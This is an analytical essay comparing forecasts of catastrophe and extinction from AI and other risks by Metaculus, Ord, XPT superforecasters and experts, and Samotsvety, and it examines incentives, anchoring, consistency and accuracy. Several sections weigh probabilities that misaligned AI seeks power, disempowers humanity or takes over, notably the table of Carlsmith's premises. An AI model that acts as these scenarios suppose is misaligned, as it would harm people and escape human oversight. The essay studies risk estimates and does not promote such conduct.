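The series' totals in the table are also sums of separate causes, so its 80% is better compared with 81%. Ord's 60% is low partly because his total includes 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity and 1 in 50 for other such risks, such as dystopias. If only the four causes with near-extinction figures in the February 2021 table (AI, engineered pathogens, nuclear war and climate change) are counted, AI makes up 74% of his total. On this measure, the sources agree quite well that AI is most of the danger at the extreme end.

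The estimates agree less about nuclear war. Ord's figures of 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war make AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. FRI is therefore wrong about Ord when it concludes, in Hadshar's post, that he and the superforecasters both treat AI as about ten times as dangerous as nuclear war, and nuclear war as about ten times as dangerous as natural risks. A reader pointed out the contrast with Ord in the comments on FRI's announcement. The Metaculus series was close to the superforecasters' ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk in 2021, and by 2023 it had moved most of the way to Ord's.

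The ranking also changes for less severe disasters. Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, at 4% against 2.13%. In the Metaculus series, the two risks were nearly equal in February 2021, at 4.18% and 3.99%, but by September 2023 the forecast for AI was 6.16%, more than double the 2.86% for nuclear war.

### Did the forecasters influence each other?

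The sources weren't entirely independent, which makes any agreement between them weaker evidence. XPT participants could read earlier estimates in the question documents. One reader of the report found seven such estimates for AI risk, of which four were exactly 5% and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The reader suspected that the experts had stayed close to the 5%, while superforecasters were better at ignoring it.

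None of the seven matches a Ragnarök figure, so Metaculus was apparently not on the list. The 1 in 10 is almost certainly Ord's. (The 0.05% may be Fodor's. If so, the 0.0005% in FRI's comparison is probably a conversion error, since 0.05% written as a decimal is 0.0005.) The organisers did know of Metaculus, because Williams says a Metaculus question inspired the XPT's definition of "humans". Participants could have looked up the site's forecasts themselves.

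Anchoring could have pushed the forecasts either way. A participant who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others had treated the estimates by Ord and Carlsmith as the "doomer" view and hadn't wanted to go above them. If so, the list held down the highest forecasts, even if it also pulled up some of the low ones.

FRI's survey of the public shows how strong such effects can be. When FRI asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. An FRI employee replied in the comments on the announcement that experts mostly had settled views already, and that superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Both points are plausible, but FRI didn't run the same test on either group, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

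The XPT's experts gave estimates closer to Ord's than its superforecasters did, and some of that may reflect exposure to the same books and arguments. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Ord helped found that movement, and Besiroglu published his summary on its forum.

The early Ragnarök forecasts came before *The Precipice*, so they can't have been anchored on it. *Forecasting thread existential risk* (2020) quotes community results from 2019 in which AI already made up 79% of the near-extinction risk. Later users may well have read Ord, though his 10% is hard to copy into a series that asks for the probability in three parts. Metaculus users are more likely to anchor on each other, since the site shows them the community prediction, whereas XPT participants wrote down a first answer before their teams discussed it.

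## How much weight should these forecasts carry against expert judgement?

Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so the debate over how much weight to give the Ragnarök series has mostly been about the forecasters. It began within a week of Besiroglu's forum post.

### Incentives

In February 2021, a forecaster who posts as Linch warned readers of Tamay Besiroglu's table not to defer to Metaculus blindly. Linch quoted a commenter on a question about human extinction who recommended entering the lowest possible probability, because that forecast earns the most points if humanity survives and nobody will care about the score if it doesn't. The commenter called this "pseudo humorous", but Linch suspected that some users took such comments seriously or were flippant about these questions for other reasons.

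The arithmetic behind the joke is sound. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, someone who believes the risk is p and enters q expects a score of

p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

The expected score is highest when q = p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. But if nobody is left to suffer the penalty in the first term, only the second term matters, and it is highest when q is as close to zero as the site allows.

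Pablo, another forum user, replied that points awarded in 2100 are worth practically nothing to anyone forecasting now. He gave Metaculus a 6% chance of still existing then, a user a 1% chance of being alive, and a user in that position perhaps a 15% chance of caring:

0.06 × 0.01 × 0.15 ≈ 0.00009

That is roughly 1 in 10,000, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the reward for cheating. Linch thought the chance of being alive was somewhat higher. Pablo conceded that forecasters might be tempted to cheat on questions with shorter deadlines.

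Pablo's reply counters the cheating argument, but it also removes the usual reason to trust a forecasting site. If points in 2100 are worthless, they give forecasters no incentive to be careful either, so the forecasts depend on how much people care about being right.

The temptation to understate the risk also varies between questions. Most users would live to see their scores after a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but few would after one that kills 95%. Any such cheating should therefore lower the near-extinction figures more than the catastrophe figures.

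Prediction markets have a similar problem, because a bet on extinction can never pay out. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, the LessWrong post behind the 13.2% figure, describes a market that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set up to try to get around this. The market returns all stakes before the answer is known, so people bet on how the price will move. Its price implied a 13% chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030, compared with 5% on an ordinary market. The different incentive may explain some of that gap, but people who share Yudkowsky's views may also have been more likely to find his market.

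Linch made the good point that Metaculus is unusually public and puts numbers on everything, so its errors are easy to see, while other sources may have larger errors that nobody notices.

### Effort and selection

In September 2022, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong track records, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25% (Samotsvety, 2022). In the comments on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, a reader linked to the Ragnarök results and asked why Metaculus had only 2 to 2.5%.

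Eli Lifland, who wrote the post, said he gave Metaculus little weight on AI because its users have an incentive to make very shallow forecasts on many questions, and anyone can open an account. He guessed that fewer than 20% of those who forecast on AI had done as much work as reading Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Most members of Samotsvety had read it, though some had only skimmed it or watched a presentation. The group had also discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings.

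The Metaculus prediction, which gives more weight to users with better records, should address part of this objection. Lifland found that its log score was 0.438 when questions resolved, compared with 0.426 for the community prediction (higher is better). Averaged over the life of each question, the scores were 0.280 and 0.261. The 0.012 gap at resolution is roughly like giving 60.6% instead of 60% to what happened. The two aggregates have differed threefold on near-extinction, and such a small advantage on ordinary questions is a weak reason to prefer the Metaculus prediction's lower figure.

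The thread was mostly about skill and effort, but the two numbers also measure different things. Samotsvety's 25% was the chance that misaligned AI takes over if no catastrophe happens before anyone builds AI with advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness. That includes a takeover that leaves everyone alive, which the Ragnarök series would not count.

The condition has little effect on the 25%. Besiroglu's essay put the chance of any catastrophe this century at 18%, and even if all of that risk came before such AI, the 25% would fall only to about 20%. The definition of takeover could matter more. In June 2022, the Metaculus prediction for the series implied a 3.06% chance of an AI catastrophe. For that to be consistent with 25%, about seven in eight takeovers would have to kill fewer than a tenth of humanity. That's possible, but most of the gap is probably real disagreement.

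Some of the gap between the Samotsvety and Metaculus forecasts may come from who joined Samotsvety. Lifland calculated a separate figure of 14% for the five of the eleven forecasters who hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism beforehand. That is still about six times the Metaculus figure, though five people is a small sample. The eleven forecasters' answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Lifland's own was 35%, and he could imagine ending up between 10% and 90% after more thought. He told readers to treat the group's numbers as "a few data points among many".

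Lifland also rated Samotsvety above superforecasters, partly because superforecasters had got a COVID-19 question badly wrong. Another commenter objected that bad forecasts by any group are easy to find if you look for them, and that a fair comparison needs questions chosen in advance. A superforecaster in the thread agreed that superforecasters don't always try as hard as they could.

Tamay Besiroglu had already conceded much of this in *A Global Catastrophe This Century*. He wrote that Metaculus does well on events months or a few years away, but that there is little evidence this skill extends to forecasts decades ahead. He saw no very strong reason to expect the incentives to produce good forecasts. He also thought people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to enter forecasts and keep them up to date. That bias would raise the numbers, whereas the cheating Linch described would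 lower them, so it isn't clear whether to adjust the forecasts up or down.

He still thought that combining hundreds of good forecasters' predictions was probably one of the best cheap ways to produce such estimates and keep them current. He also thought that people who listen to any speculation about global catastrophes should take these numbers "at least somewhat seriously". The objections above don't refute this modest claim, but they make it hard to rank Metaculus above a specialist who has spent years on the subject.

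### Do the answers fit together?

Michael Dickens usually believes whatever Metaculus forecasts, but not about existential risk. In *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* (July 2025), he complained that its forecasts seem to contradict each other. One question put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.3%. For near-extinction, the series implied a 12.16% chance using the community prediction and 3.66% using the Metaculus prediction. Dickens felt better about Toby Ord's estimates than about any forecasting platform or expert survey.

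A commenter, skmmcj, replied that extinction and near-extinction are different events. By then the extinction question stood at 0.5%. The series gave a 35% chance of a global catastrophe and a 10% chance that such a catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, which implies a 3.5% chance of near-extinction. The reply is correct, because the two forecasts are compatible if about one near-extinction in seven kills everybody. Even the 0.3% and 12.16% forecasts are compatible if only one near-extinction in forty leaves no survivors.

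But the 3.5% is a community prediction for the same event as Dickens's 12.16%, and it is less than a third as large. The two figures may differ because they were recorded at different times, since the 12.16% could date from September 2023, as the 3.66% beside it seems to.

The AI questions provide another test, because the chance of near-extinction from AI can't be higher than the chance from all causes combined. But the figures in the LessWrong post imply 6.6% for AI, almost twice the commenter's 3.5% for all causes.

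| Community predictions | Event | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably early 2025 | Near-extinction from AI | 33% × 40% × 50% | 6.6% |
| July 2025 | Near-extinction from any cause | 35% × 10% | 3.5% |
| Late October 2025 | Near-extinction from AI | 35% × 27% × 30% | 2.8% |

The dates differ here too, and the October figure for AI is below the July total. The difference leaves 0.7 percentage points for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else, which is little but not absurdly so. So the failure may reflect how much the forecasts changed during 2025.

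In 2021, a commenter under Tamay's post gave a more basic reason to expect such clashes, which is that different users forecast on each question. The clashes therefore don't show that any forecaster reasoned badly, but this doesn't help anyone who wants to quote a single number.

Experts don't do better on this test. Dickens also looked at a 2023 survey of AI experts, in which the median estimate was a 5% chance of AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by humans losing control of AI, even though the second event is part of the first. Ord's estimates avoid this inconsistency because one person made them all, which makes them easier to use, but a single author can also be consistently wrong. Dickens puts the risk from AI at 50% by 2100, five times Ord's figure for a slightly longer period.

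### Showing superforecasters the arguments

The philosopher William MacAskill once suggested how outsiders might judge between the camps. In a forum discussion that seems to date from 2019 and early 2020, he said he had lowered his estimate of total existential risk this century from about 20% to less than 1%. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) would have given much higher numbers, but he thought people who already worried about these risks were more likely to work there. He expected superforecasters who had heard all the arguments to give estimates closer to his than to the typical FHI researcher's, and said he would change his view if they didn't.

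MacAskill supported his view with a Metaculus forecast of a 0.5% chance that at least 95% of people would be dead by 2100. Linch was unimpressed by the figure. On a question about a climate catastrophe, a single comment that Linch called "not-very-informative" had moved the community median from 24% to 10%. Forecasters with careful reasons for the 24% would presumably have been harder to sway.

Linch also doubted that superforecasters were much better on unfamiliar problems, having seen their early reasoning about COVID-19. Linch guessed that they would end up near the FHI view if they read the arguments very carefully, but admitted that people tend to overestimate how many others will agree with them. A superforecaster added that the result would depend on who was on the panel, and that they could pick five colleagues to guarantee either answer.

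Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, has since run something close to MacAskill's test. It had a group of superforecasters review Carlsmith's report, which splits the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises. Carlsmith compared their answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each probability assumes that the premises before it are true.

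| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the relevant kind of AI by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligning it is much harder than building it misaligned | 40% | 58% |
| Some of it seeks power and does enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| This ends in the disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
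| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They expected the technology to arrive and to be hard to align, but they thought people would contain the damage. Their medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall answer of 1%. Multiplying medians from the Ragnarök series could also give a figure well below the forecasters' overall estimate.

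MacAskill seems to have been right about what superforecasters would say, since they answered 1% and their median for extinction from all causes in the XPT was also 1%. But Samotsvety's forecasters discussed the same report, and almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by 2070, with many at 10% or more. The superforecasters' medians for the first five premises imply a chance of about 0.5%. Two groups of proven forecasters therefore gave estimates at least ten times apart after reading the same argument, much as the superforecaster in the earlier discussion had warned.

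Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he wasn't sure how far to trust their numbers on questions with such distant deadlines. He also considered the last premise partly philosophical. Still, he accepted that if higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him at least a little less worried. By the same reasoning, an expert who dismisses forecasters' low numbers as uninformative should also be willing to dismiss high ones.

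### Accuracy so far

More debate has done little to change either side's views. Karger and colleagues report that neither side of the XPT materially changed the other's views in four months. In a later project, people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the disagreement about AI, and Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that they converged very little. The remaining hope is that short-range results will show whom to believe.

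In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 of the 172 XPT questions whose answers were known. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

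The overall tie conceals a difference on AI. Everyone underestimated its progress, and superforecasters did so by more:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
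| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so it is safer to treat them as little more than one observation, which favours the experts by between two and four to one. If the outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The experts also made some bad forecasts. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million.

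Accuracy on these 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so it gives no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophic risk or the experts' high ones.

Newer forecasts have missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had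 reached 94% by September.

By contrast, some of the people most worried about AI overestimated how fast it would progress. Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions and found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later revised this to about 75%, which is still a smaller error than most forecasters made.

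### From speed to catastrophe

To see what these errors mean for the risk of catastrophe, it helps to split the estimate in two:

P(AI catastrophe by 2100) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given powerful AI)

Faster progress raises the first factor, the chance of powerful AI, but that chance is often already high. In the later project, Karger told 80,000 Hours, the sceptics gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 and the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1%, and the worried group put it at 25%. Raising the sceptics' 90% to 100% would move their risk estimate from 0.1% to 0.11%.

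Their disagreement is over the second factor, and benchmark scores are much weaker evidence about that. Someone can predict every score correctly and still be wrong about whether a capable system would turn on people, or whether people could stop it. Effects on the world don't follow automatically from capabilities either. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though they underestimated the technology.

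Speed could still affect the second factor, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare and more years of exposure before 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing, and if the sceptics expect AI progress to be too slow, some of the risk they assign to later centuries belongs in this one. In the XPT's follow-up survey, the superforecasters' estimate rose from 0.225% for AI extinction to 1% for extinction from any cause when they assumed very capable AI by 2070, still far below the experts' 6%. By the superforecasters' own reasoning, then, their mistakes about speed justify raising their estimate severalfold, but not all the way to the experts' number.

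It is uncertain how far any of this applies to the Ragnarök series, since neither the Forecasting Research Institute nor Todd scored the series' forecasters as a group. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the probability of AI near-extinction implied by the series' community prediction fell from 7.5% to 2.8%, even though AI progress was outpacing most forecasts.
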